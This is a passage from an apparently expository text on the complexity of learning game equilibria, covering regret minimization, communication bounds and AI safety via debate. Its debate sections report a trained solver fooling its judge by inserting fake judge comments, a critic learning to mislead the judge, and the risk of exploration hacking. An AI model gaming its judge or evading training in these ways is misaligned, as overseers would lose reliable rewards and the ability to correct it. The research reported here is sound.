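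Babichenko, who makes this argument, notes that it covers most learning rules that game theorists study. Regret-based rules need only the payoffs that each strategy would have earned against the others' actual moves. The same payoffs are enough for rules that respond to the last round, such as best-reply and logit dynamics, and for evolutionary rules such as replicator dynamics, in which successful strategies spread. With n players and two strategies each, finding these payoffs takes at most 2n queries per round. The exponential query bound for well-supported ε-Nash equilibria therefore means that all these rules need 2^Ω(n) rounds to reach such an equilibrium in some games.

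The lower bounds are harder to extend to fictitious play when there are more than two players. Each player then responds to a combination of several average strategies, and computing exact expected payoffs against that combination can take exponentially many payoff queries. Sampling gives only approximate payoffs, so Babichenko's bound for such rules assumes that players react continuously to small changes in payoffs. Fictitious play doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a small change in payoffs can switch a player's best response. Two-player games avoid the problem because the payoff against an opponent's average strategy is an average of payoffs from earlier rounds.

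In each round of regret-based learning, two players with N strategies each together read one row and one column, or 2N − 1 entries. An algorithm needs N^(2−o(1)) queries to find an ε-Nash equilibrium for a small constant ε, so the players need N^(1−o(1)) rounds, which is 2^((1−o(1))n) when N = 2^n. For coarse correlated equilibria, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about a third of a round, because the game with one good row requires about 2N/3 queries. In that game, a row player who sees what all her strategies would have earned finds the good row after one round.

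Learning is much harder for a player who sees only the payoff of the strategy she used. Each round amounts to one payoff query, so she needs at least 2N/3 − 1 rounds to find the good row.

### External regret and multiplicative weights

Let r_t(i) be what strategy i would earn in round t, and let p_t(i) be the probability with which the player uses it. Her external regret after T rounds is

max over k of Σ_t r_t(k) − Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) · r_t(i),

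the gap between the best single strategy in hindsight and her own expected total. If each player's external regret is at most εT, their play forms an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. To draw from it, a mediator picks one of the T rounds at random and then draws each player's strategy from the mix that the player used in that round.

Multiplicative weights keeps external regret low by favouring strategies that have done well so far:

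p_t(i) is proportional to exp(η · (r_1(i) + … + r_(t−1)(i))).

The number η sets how fast the player reacts. Suppose an opponent has played rock twice in rock-paper-scissors. Over the two rounds, rock would have earned 1, paper 2 and scissors 0. With η = 0.5 the weights are e^0.5, e^1 and e^0, so the player chooses rock with probability 0.31, paper with 0.51 and scissors with 0.19.

For payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = √(ln N/T), the regret is at most 2√(T ln N) whatever the opponent does, a standard bound that Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, build on. The average regret per round is therefore at most ε once

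T ≥ 4 ln N/ε².

With n = 40 and ε = 0.1, this is about 11,100 rounds. Each round updates 2^40 (about 1.1 × 10^12) weights, so at a billion updates a second, one round takes 18 minutes and the whole run takes 141 days. Doubling n to 80 doubles the number of rounds but squares the number of weights, so a single round takes 38 million years.

The player can compute any one weight from the history of play, so she doesn't have to store them all. The difficulty is drawing a strategy with probability proportional to its weight. In the game with one good row, that row's weight grows while all the others stay at 1, and a player who can only look up payoffs still has to search for the row. Even with a best-response oracle, she needs order √N work in the worst case, by Hazan and Koren's bound.

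### Players who know only their own payoffs

Payoff query counts include a player's queries about her own payoffs, which she may already know. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's choices depend only on her own payoffs and the history of play. Uncoupled players learn about each other's payoffs only by watching each other's moves. If two players have 2^n strategies each, a move is an n-bit string, so T rounds of play convey at most 2nT bits.

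The communication complexity of an equilibrium is the number of bits that players must exchange to find one when each knows only their own payoff table and has unlimited time to compute. If it is C, uncoupled players need at least C/(2n) rounds. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) use this argument to turn bounds on bits into bounds on rounds. Conversely, players can use their moves to send messages, as *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes, so the number of bits and the number of rounds for the best uncoupled rule are the same up to a factor of order n.

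Hiding a good row doesn't help prove bounds on communication, because the row player sees it in her own table. A hard game has to split the relevant information between the players. Babichenko gives a simple example for exact equilibria. One player hides in one of N places and the other looks in one of them. A random half of the places are so bad for the hider that she never uses them, but the seeker doesn't know which half. In every exact coarse correlated equilibrium, the seeker looks in each good place equally often and never in a bad one, so the players must exchange order N bits. If an error of 1/N is acceptable, they need no communication, because the seeker can choose each place with equal probability. He then finds the hider with probability 1/N, and at best he could raise that to 2/N.

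Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that to find a pure Nash equilibrium, or an exact mixed one, players may have to exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players. Babichenko reports that writing down an exact mixed equilibrium can itself take exponentially many digits, because the probabilities may need doubly exponential precision even when all payoffs are 0, 1 or 2. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, note that Hart and Mansour's bound for exact mixed equilibria is only polynomial in the length of the answer.

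Approximate Nash equilibria don't have this problem, because short ones always exist, and each player can check a proposed one privately and report the result with one bit. But Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding one is still hard. For a small constant ε, two players must exchange at least N^δ = 2^(δn) bits, for some constant δ > 0. For n players with two strategies each, the bound is 2^Ω(n) bits, even if a small constant fraction of the players may play badly.

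### Splitting a hidden path between two players

The proof adapts the imitation game, in which the row player chooses x to match the column player's y, and the column player chooses y to match f(x). In the original game, the column player knows f and can find the fixed point alone, so Babichenko and Rubinstein split the information about the hidden path between the players. For each vertex, the row player holds a long list of bits and the column player holds a position in that list. The bit at that position records whether the path passes through the vertex, and two more pairs of list and position give the vertices before and after it. Neither player's data alone reveals the path. A "simulation theorem" from communication complexity shows that the players can do little better than look up vertices one after another.

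The column player's payoffs can no longer contain f, since he doesn't know it. The players have to work out f as part of the game, so each strategy now also includes some claims:

1. The column player names the vertex near x, along with his positions for that vertex.
2. The row player reports the bits that she finds at those positions.
3. The column player's target for y is the value of f(x) that these bits imply.

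Each player earns more for correct claims, so in an approximate equilibrium the claims are almost always right, and the players' choices of x and y reveal an approximate fixed point of f.

These claims increase the number of strategies, since every extra bit doubles it. In Babichenko and Rubinstein's version the claims are long enough to make the exponent δ very small. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, rebuilt the hidden path so that a constant number of bits is enough to describe what happens at a vertex. They also used the fact that each coordinate of f(x) depends on only a small part of x. With these and other savings they proved a bound of

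N^(2−o(1)) = 2^((2−o(1))n) bits

for a small constant ε. Since a round conveys only 2n bits, the number of rounds must be at least 2^((2−o(1))n) as well. This is roughly the square of the bound from payoff queries, because a round uses 2N queries but only 2n bits. Simply sending an entire payoff table takes order N² bits, so no uncoupled learning rule is much faster than full disclosure. The uncoupled rules that game theorists had shown to reach approximate Nash equilibria work by exhaustive search: a player who could do better switches to a random strategy and tries again.

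The bound does not apply to zero-sum games, where each player can deduce the other's payoffs from their own. It also does not apply to large errors. Göös and Rubinstein cite a protocol by Czumaj and colleagues that finds a 0.382-approximate Nash equilibrium of any two-player game when the players exchange a number of bits polynomial in n.

### Swap regret

Low external regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria. For correlated equilibria, players need low swap regret, which compares their play with every rule f that replaces each strategy with another:

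max over f of Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) · (r_t(f(i)) − r_t(i)).

If each player's swap regret is at most εT, the same averaging over rounds gives an ε-correlated equilibrium. Low external regret does not ensure low swap regret. Two players who keep cycling through the six non-tied pairs in rock-paper-scissors have no external regret but an average swap regret of 1/4. Swap regret also matters when an opponent plans ahead. According to Peng and Rubinstein, such an opponent can manipulate many common learners that have low external regret, but not learners with low swap regret.

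A player can keep swap regret low by running multiplicative weights over all N^N replacement rules. Since ln(N^N) = N ln N, this takes about 4N ln N/ε² rounds, which is exponential in n. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a more practical algorithm in 2007, but it also needs on the order of N log N/ε² rounds. They asked whether a player who may use mixed strategies could use fewer rounds.

In 2023, two groups independently showed that she can. Peng and Rubinstein, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, gave nearly identical algorithms that bring average swap regret below ε in

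(log N)^Õ(1/ε)

rounds, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For constant ε and N = 2^n, this is polynomial in n.

### Fast and slow learners

The algorithm runs several copies of a learner with low external regret, each on a different timescale. With two copies and nine rounds, the schedule is:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow copy** | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | x₃ | x₃ | x₃ |
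| **Fast copy** | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |

Each entry is a mixed strategy. The slow copy treats every three rounds as one and learns from their average payoffs. The fast copy updates every round but restarts from scratch every three rounds. In each round, the player follows each copy with probability 1/2.

To bound the swap regret, let S₀ be the average payoff of the best fixed strategy over all nine rounds. Let S₁ be the average payoff of someone who could pick the best strategy for each block of three rounds, and S₂ that of someone who could pick the best strategy for every single round. Suppose the learners guarantee average external regret of at most δ. The slow copy then earns at least S₀ − δ. Since its mixed strategy stays the same throughout a block, no replacement rule can make it earn more than S₁. The fast copy earns at least S₁ − δ, and no replacement rule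 can make it earn more than S₂. The player's average swap regret is therefore at most

½(S₁ − S₀ + δ) + ½(S₂ − S₁ + δ) = ½(S₂ − S₀) + δ ≤ ½ + δ.

The terms with S₁ cancel. With d copies, each updating M times as often as the next slower one, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. Here M is the number of updates a single copy needs to reach external regret δ. The average swap regret after M^d rounds is then at most 1/d + δ.

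For n = 40 and ε = 0.5, three copies with δ = 1/6 are enough. Multiplicative weights then needs M ≈ 4,000, so the new algorithm takes about 6 × 10^10 rounds, compared with 5 × 10^14 for the older method with N^N rules. For the same n and ε = 0.1, the new algorithm needs twelve copies with δ = 1/60 and about 10^67 rounds, while the older method needs only 10^16. At this accuracy, the new algorithm needs fewer rounds once n is in the hundreds. At n = 1,000 it needs about 10^84 rounds and the older method 3 × 10^306, so neither is practical. Dagan and colleagues state that their method improves on the earlier ones when ε is much larger than log log N/log N.

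The argument depends on N only through M, so the method also works with infinitely many strategies if some learner has low external regret. Dagan and colleagues use this to settle an open question, proving that games with finite Littlestone dimension have ε-correlated equilibria for every ε > 0.

The low round count depends on treating the player's mixed strategy as her move. If she must instead play one pure strategy per round, and regret is measured on those choices, she needs on the order of N/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Mansour had already proved a bound of this kind, which is exponential in n even for constant ε.

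### What this means for correlated equilibria

Babichenko's 2019 survey listed the communication complexity of ε-correlated equilibria in two-player games as open, and the new algorithm settled it for constant ε. Peng and Rubinstein's protocol needs only the row player to learn. In each round, she draws on the order of log² N/ε³ strategies from her current mix and sends the list to the column player, who plays his best response to it. Her algorithm keeps her swap regret low, and his is low because each of his moves is nearly optimal in the round he makes it. The protocol uses (log N)^O(1/ε) bits in total.

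An algorithm that uses payoff queries instead of messages has to read all the payoffs against each sampled strategy, so the number of queries rises to N · (log N)^O(1/ε). For two players with N = 2^n strategies each and a small constant ε, the bounds are now as follows.

| Equilibrium | Payoff queries | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ε-coarse correlated | 2^n, up to a polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
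| ε-correlated | 2^n, up to a polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| ε-Nash | 2^((2−o(1))n) | 2^((2−o(1))n) |

Uncoupled players can thus reach an approximate correlated equilibrium, but not an approximate Nash equilibrium, in a number of rounds polynomial in n. However, the algorithm of Dagan and colleagues still takes order N steps per round, on average, when the strategies have no special structure.

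A player who sees only the payoff of the strategy she used can also keep swap regret low. Dagan and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in N · (log N/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds. For constant ε, this is within a factor polynomial in n of the lower bound from the game with one good row.

### An adversary that walks through a tree

The number of rounds in the new algorithm grows exponentially with 1/ε, and both groups proved that some such growth is unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues use an adversary that sets payoffs using a binary tree with T leaves, where each vertex is one of the learner's strategies. In round t, the adversary randomly picks a vertex on the path from the root to the t-th leaf from the left, with lower vertices more likely to be picked. That vertex gets a payoff of 1 and all others get 0.

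Vertices near the root rarely yield a payoff but stay on the path much longer than vertices near the leaves, which yield payoffs more often. A learner who plays some vertex v while the path goes through its left child would have done better by playing that child. But she can cancel this regret by continuing to play v after the path moves to the right child, because the left child then yields nothing.

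To prevent this, the adversary gives every vertex a twin. Halfway through the time that v is on the path, it tosses a coin, and on heads the twin replaces v for the second half. With probability 1/4, v loses its place in this way while its left child keeps its own. The learner then has no later rounds in which playing v would make up for the payoffs she missed. If N is at least 4T, every learner's average swap regret is at least of order 1/log⁶ T. The adversary can choose its whole random sequence before play starts. To get average swap regret below ε, a learner therefore needs at least

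exp(Ω(ε^(−1/6))) rounds or about N/ε² rounds, whichever is smaller,

ignoring logarithmic factors in the second term. Dagan and colleagues raise the exponent from 1/6 to 1/3 with an adversary that reacts to the learner.

### The same adversary in extensive-form games

In an extensive-form game whose tree has m terminal nodes, the number of strategies is at most exponential in m, so the 2023 algorithms need m^Õ(1/ε) rounds. Each round can be fast because efficient learners with low external regret exist for these games. Those learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in only on the order of m/ε² rounds, which raises the question of whether low swap regret can also be achieved in a number of rounds polynomial in m and 1/ε.

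The tree adversary doesn't directly apply to extensive-form games. It rewards a single strategy and gives nothing to the rest, but payoffs in an extensive-form game belong to terminal nodes, which many strategies share. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a simple game. The learner picks a number from 1 to k, the environment picks one of L positions, and the learner answers plus or minus. A strategy is a number and a string of L signs, one for each position. With k = 10 and L = 1,000, the tree has 20,000 terminal nodes and the learner has about 10^302 strategies.

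In each round, the adversary has a target that, like the learner's choice, consists of a number and a string of signs. If the learner picks a different number, she gets 0. Otherwise the environment picks a random position, and she gets 1 if her sign there matches the target's and −1 if it doesn't. Her expected payoff is 1 if she matches the whole string. A string unrelated to the target agrees with it in about half of the positions, so its expected payoff is close to 0. For strings of length L = 1,000, the probability that two random strings have an expected payoff above 0.2 or below −0.2 against each other is less than 1 in 200 million. Random strings can therefore serve as separate strategies, even though payoffs are assigned to terminal nodes.

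The adversary gives each vertex of the binary tree its own random target, using one number for each level, and then follows the same sequence as before. A learner gains little by playing strings that partly resemble several targets. Within a level, the adversary never returns to an old target after moving on, so only the latest target that a string resembles can still add to the learner's payoff. Resembling a target that hasn't appeared yet would take an extremely lucky guess. The proof uses this to turn any learner for the extensive-form game into a learner for the original problem with about the same swap regret.

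The result is that a learner needs

exp(Ω(min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}))

rounds to guarantee average swap regret below ε. The exponents follow from the size of the construction. The tree has k levels, and T is exponential in k. The unavoidable regret ε is of order 1/k⁶, so k is of order ε^(−1/6). For the random strings to be distinguishable at this accuracy, L must be of order k/ε², or k^13. The game then has order k^14 terminal nodes, so k is of order m^(1/14). The version that Anagnostides and colleagues published in November 2026 has the same exponents and writes d for the number of terminal nodes.

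This bound rules out any guarantee that is polynomial in m and 1/ε, even for a learner with unlimited computation. But it is very weak for games of realistic size. If a game has m = 10^14 terminal nodes, then m^(1/14) = 10, and e^10 is only about 22,000. When ε is constant, the bound is also constant, so it is consistent with the 2023 algorithms.

### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and similarly for every other forecast. Swap regret first arose in work on calibration by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. The bound for extensive-form games also limits forecasters who must predict many quantities at once.

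Suppose that before each round a forecaster predicts the payoffs at all m terminal nodes, and the player chooses a best response to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average payoffs over all rounds with the same forecast match that forecast, so no other response would have done better on average in those rounds. Calibrated forecasts therefore lead to low swap regret. If a forecaster could always become calibrated in a number of rounds polynomial in m and 1/ε, the player's swap regret would fall just as fast, which the theorem rules out. Anagnostides and colleagues report that Fishelson, Golowich, Mohri and Schneider used this argument to prove an exponential lower bound for high-dimensional calibration. The best earlier bound, by Binghui Peng, was quasipolynomial.

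### When all players use a chosen algorithm

The bounds on swap regret apply to a learner facing an adversary. In a game, the payoffs depend on the other players' strategies, and players who all follow the same well-chosen algorithm are much more predictable. Peng and Rubinstein cite algorithms whose average swap regret falls like N/T, up to logarithmic factors, when every player uses them. Reaching ε then takes order N/ε rounds instead of N/ε². This is better for small ε but still exponential in n.

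In games with short descriptions, players who cooperate can need far fewer rounds. Babichenko observes that they can tell each other their payoffs. In an extensive-form game with m terminal nodes, each player could use their first moves to spell out m payoffs, digit by digit. The players could then each compute the same correlated equilibrium privately and cycle through its strategy profiles in the right proportions. The opening moves would soon make up only a small part of the history. These rules are uncoupled and need a number of rounds polynomial in m and 1/ε, although the private computation might take exponential time. They would do very badly against an adversary, and a selfish player might prefer to lie about her payoffs. But because such rules exist, the exponential bound for extensive-form games does not apply to all uncoupled learning.

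Cooperation does not help in this way for approximate Nash equilibria in games with arbitrary payoff tables, because the communication bound of Göös and Rubinstein covers every pair of uncoupled rules, including rules designed to work together.

Bounds on learning also do not carry over to a central computer. Against an adversary, a learner needs on the order of log N/ε² rounds to achieve even low external regret, so ten more digits of accuracy multiply the number of rounds by 10^20. A linear program with access to the whole payoff table does not have this limitation. For extensive-form games, it is still open whether a central algorithm can compute an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in m and log(1/ε).

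## Best responses with random noise, and debate between language models

Multiplicative weights finds an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game in only order log N rounds, but in each round the player must draw one of N strategies with probability proportional to its weight. One call to a best-response oracle that adds random noise can make this draw. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) use such an oracle to study debates between language models, where the strategies are all possible texts.

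### Following a perturbed leader

Let R(i) be the total payoff that strategy i would have earned against the opponent's moves so far. A plain best-response oracle returns the current leader, the strategy with the highest R(i). A smoothed best-response oracle draws an independent random bonus z(i) for every strategy and returns the strategy with the highest R(i) + z(i). In follow-the-perturbed-leader, the player calls this smoothed oracle once per round and plays its answer. James Hannan had the idea in 1957, and *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) extended it to large structured problems.

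An example from lecture slides by Mohri shows how badly a player can do without the bonuses. There are two strategies, a and b. In the first round a earns 1/2 and b earns nothing. Then b earns 1 in the second round, a earns 1 in the third, and they keep alternating. Before each of these later rounds, the plain oracle returns the strategy that is ahead by 1/2, which is always the one about to earn nothing. Over 100 rounds the player earns 0, although she would have earned about 50 by sticking to either strategy.

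Large bonuses make a lead of 1/2 almost irrelevant. A convenient choice is z(i) = −ln(−ln u)/η, where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each strategy. Statisticians call this a Gumbel distribution, and it has a useful property: the oracle returns strategy i with probability proportional to

exp(η · R(i)).

Multiplicative weights uses exactly these probabilities. With η = 0.083, the player in the example picks the leader 51% of the time and the other strategy 49%, so she earns about 49.

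Two observations bound her expected regret in general:

- Suppose she could add the current round's payoffs to the totals before choosing. She would then earn at least as much as the best single strategy, minus at most ln N/η because the bonuses sometimes mislead her.
- Her totals are in fact one round out of date. But one round multiplies each strategy's probability by at most e^η, so the delay costs her at most η per round.

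Her regret after T rounds is therefore at most ln N/η + ηT. Smaller bonuses distort her choices less but make them less stable. The bound is smallest at η = √(ln N/T), where it equals 2√(T ln N), as with multiplicative weights. For N = 2^100 and an average regret of 0.1, she needs about 28,000 rounds, with one call per round. If the opponent reacts to her moves, she has to draw new bonuses every round, because otherwise he could learn them.

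The same contrast appears on a larger scale in Hazan and Koren's game, which has √N blocks, each hiding one good strategy. A player who follows the plain oracle can lose every round, because the oracle can always return a good strategy whose block has just passed. The smoothed oracle picks at random among the good strategies, most of which belong to later blocks and still avoid losses. With N = 2^40, there are about a million blocks. If the bonuses are tuned for a million rounds, the player loses most of the first 2,700 rounds, while the bad strategies still outweigh the good ones because there are so many more of them. After that she rarely loses until the last few thousand blocks.

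### What one noisy call costs

This is consistent with the √N lower bound for best-response oracles, because that bound is for plain oracles and a noisy call can make much more progress than a plain one. On Hazan and Koren's hill, every corner above the opponent's is a best response. A plain oracle may return a neighbour only one step up, but an oracle with small random bonuses returns a random higher corner. On average, each noisy call removes about half of the corners still above the player, and she reaches the peak after about 70 calls when N = 2^100.

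Chen and colleagues count a noisy call as one unit of time, as Hazan and Koren do for a call without noise. But the noise consists of N independent numbers, far too many to draw when N = 2^100. An oracle could avoid drawing them only if it had another way to sample from the same distribution.

A player with a plain best-response oracle and payoff queries can't efficiently simulate a noisy best-response oracle for every game. When N = 2^100, follow-the-perturbed-leader makes about 1,100 noisy calls to get average regret below 1/2. In the game with hidden blocks, a player without the noisy oracle has to examine at least √N/4 strategies to do the same, so simulating each noisy call would take her at least 2.5 × 10^11 steps on average.

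In games with more structure, fewer random numbers can be enough. A driver who has 2^n routes on a map with 2n roads can add a random bonus to each road and use an ordinary shortest-path program to find the best route. This works because a route's travel time is the sum of the times on its roads. Hazan and Koren point out that Kalai and Vempala's method needs linear payoffs like these in a low-dimensional space, which their own hard games don't have.

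*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) gives a more general condition. The player draws a few random numbers and makes each strategy's bonus a different weighted sum of them. If strategies are n-bit strings, for example, she can draw one number per bit and add up the numbers for the bits that equal 1. This takes n random numbers instead of 2^n, and the regret is of order n√T. A plain oracle can handle these bonuses if, for every bit, the opponent has a move that rewards exactly the strategies in which that bit is 1, because the player can then add random amounts of these moves to the history she submits. Hazan and Koren's hard games can't contain such moves, since a fast algorithm would then exist for them.

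A language model can sample one of 2^n texts piece by piece, in time that depends on the text's length and not on N. To serve as a smoothed oracle, it would have to produce each text i with probability proportional to exp(η · R(i)), where R(i) measures how well text i would have done against the opponent's earlier arguments. Training a model on a judge's rewards makes high-scoring texts more likely, but no theorem guarantees that it produces these probabilities.

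### Regret against replacement rules

Low external regret is enough for zero-sum games, which include most forms of debate. For other games, Chen and colleagues also want low internal regret. This compares the player's results with what she would have earned by replacing one strategy i with another strategy j throughout. (Swap regret lets her replace all her strategies at once.)

Low internal regret means little on its own when N is huge, because a player who always chooses uniformly among the N strategies has almost none, though she has learned nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider the N rules of the form "always play k", which measure external regret. With the N² rules for internal regret, this makes N² + N rules. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

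1. Draw a random bonus for every rule, and ask the oracle which rule has the highest total of past gain and bonus. Do this S times.
2. Average the S answers into one rule, which moves some probability from strategy to strategy.
3. Find a mixed strategy that the averaged rule leaves unchanged, and play it.

The averaged rule doesn't change the player's strategy, so it gains her nothing in that round. If one fixed rule would have gained her a lot over the whole game, the algorithm must have chosen its rules badly. Choosing the rules with follow-the-perturbed-leader prevents this.

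The sampling in step 1 keeps step 3 manageable. Averaging over all possible noise would give every rule positive weight, so finding an unchanged strategy would involve N unknown probabilities. The S sampled rules involve at most 2S strategies, so a linear program with order S unknowns is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, S = T ln(T/δ) samples keep the error below 1/√T in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. The regret against all N² + N rules is then of order √(T ln N).

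With the constants in the proof, reaching an average regret of 0.1 when N = 2^100 and δ = 0.01 takes about 280,000 rounds. Each round takes nearly five million noisy calls, for a total of more than 10^12. In a talk on this work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) suggested that a debate has 2^1000 strategies or more, and called the algorithm "not yet practical".

Chen and colleagues present the result as a way to compute correlated equilibria, but it does not give ε-correlated equilibria in the sense used here. Suppose each move in rock-paper-scissors comes in M identical copies. A mediator picks one of the six pairs that are not ties and then chooses a random copy of each move. No fixed strategy earns more than following the recommendations, and replacing a single copy gains at most 1/(12M), so for large M this distribution passes all N² + N tests almost perfectly.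 But a player who replaces every copy of rock with scissors, every copy of paper with rock, and every copy of scissors with paper gains 1/4. The algorithm does guarantee an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is enough for a zero-sum debate.

### Noise in debates

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two models argue about the answer to a question, and a judge who may know much less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

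Chen and colleagues tested whether noise improves such debates. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. There were at most five rounds, and after each one the judge stated how likely it thought each answer was. The experiment added noise in two ways:

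- Reward noise: each debater saw the judge's probabilities with a separate random error, whose standard deviation was 0.2.
- Debater sampling: the debaters chose their words at random with a temperature of 0.8, instead of always using the most likely next word.

The judge reached the correct verdict more often in debates with either kind of noise than in debates without noise, and most often when the two kinds were combined. The combination's advantage over the control was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). The judge also less often failed to choose an answer (p = 0.035).

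This is weak evidence that noise helps, since a standard correction for testing three noisy versions would raise the first p-value to about 0.13. The experiment also provides little evidence about the theorem. A smoothed oracle adds a separate bonus to the score of every possible text, whereas reward noise changes one number per debater. The models also didn't learn between debates, so there was no regret to reduce.

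### Training models to debate

Later studies trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used harder QuALITY questions. The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before self-play training and 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

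Whether debate helps also depends on the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates on code and logic without training the debaters. Their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that debate beat advice from a single model by about 14 to 16 points of macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy, in three of five debater-judge pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the kind of judge matters too.

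Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the most informative experiment for equilibria (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution is wrong. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

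| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The larger difference came later in training, when the solver without a critic learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. They also report that in another 2026 study, by Wells and co-authors, debate training made solutions more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge.

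To see whether training had stabilized, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. After about 40% of the training steps, neither side was clearly improving, and their strategies showed no obvious cycling. So neither player had a much better reply among the versions from nearby training steps. The test can't rule out a better reply elsewhere. Early runs, for example, had found a winning strategy that the length limit removed.

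### Has training reached an equilibrium?

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what a developer would have to show to argue that a model trained by debate is safe. One claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy. A policy determines what a model writes in every debate, not just one. The developer would have to defend three statements:

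- Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays an approximate global equilibrium.
- Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
- That local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

For the last statement, Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. In Stackelberg games, where one player commits to a strategy before the other responds, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium from the payoff table in linear time. They note that debate doesn't provide this table. If each debater can choose among 2^100 texts, the table for a single exchange has 2^200 entries, so even a linear-time algorithm would take far too long.

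Query bounds rule out a general proof that training reaches an equilibrium quickly. When a model learns only from verdicts, each debate acts as a payoff query, and a game with one good strategy among N can require order N debates. This limit also applies to common reinforcement learning methods, because they estimate the direction of improvement from the same verdicts. Even with a plain oracle that returns exact best responses, the work required is still of order √N in the worst case. A convincing argument that training is fast therefore has to use something specific about debates, judges or the models' training.

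The game with one good strategy also shows why a flat reward curve is poor evidence for a global equilibrium. Until the player finds the good strategy, every strategy she tries earns 0, so training appears to have converged even though she could earn 1. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. But a model that explores in good faith can also miss the good strategy because there are so many others.

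However, the worst-case bounds don't show that debate training fails in practice. In the hard games, the algorithm has no way to tell which strategies are worth trying, whereas a language model has already learned which arguments make sense. If it initially writes a winning argument once in a thousand attempts, it will find one after about a thousand attempts on average, even if there are 2^1000 possible texts. A judge may also give partial credit to arguments that are nearly right, while the game with one good strategy has no partial credit. Experiments are needed to measure how much these advantages help.

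Even if a model were a perfect smoothed oracle, regret bounds would not settle Buhl and colleagues' claim, which is about the policies that the trained models use. The bounds show that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, but the current strategies can keep cycling while their averages converge. To play an average strategy, a developer would have to pick a random version of the model from the training run for each debate.

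Checking whether a trained pair of debaters is near an equilibrium is easier in principle than finding such a pair, because a best response for each player shows how much that player could gain by switching strategies. Buhl and colleagues suggest a practical test in which a developer freezes one debater and trains the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward drops sharply, the pair was not near an equilibrium, but if it holds steady, the developer knows only that this training run found no better reply.

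## Game structure that removes the exponential cost

In most of the hard games described so far, one payoff reveals little about the others. One row can be good while every other row is bad, and a hidden path can turn without changing any payoff that the algorithm has seen. Many natural games don't allow this, because a short list of numbers determines the whole payoff table.

### Routes whose cost is a sum over roads

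Take again the driver who has 2^n routes on a map with 2n roads, and call the two roads at each of the n stages upper (U) and lower (L). A route's time is the sum of its road times. With two stages,

time(UU) + time(LL) = time(UL) + time(LU),

because each side counts all four roads once. If three of these routes take equally long, so does the fourth, so the network cannot hide one good route among equally bad ones. With n stages, the times of n + 1 routes determine all the others. If the opponent also makes n two-way choices and the payoff is a sum over pairs of single choices, (n + 1)² payoff queries determine the whole table. For n = 100, that is 10,201 queries for 2^200 entries.

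The driver also needs a fast way to choose a route each day. Kalai and Vempala's method provides one by adding a random number to each road rather than to each route. Suppose there are three stages, each road takes between 0 and 1 minutes, and the driver plans for 12 days. Their formula gives a range of 0 to 6 for the random numbers. On the tenth morning she might have the following figures.

| Road | Total time so far | Random addition | Sum |
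|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, upper | 4.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Stage 1, lower | 5.1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| Stage 2, upper | 6.3 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
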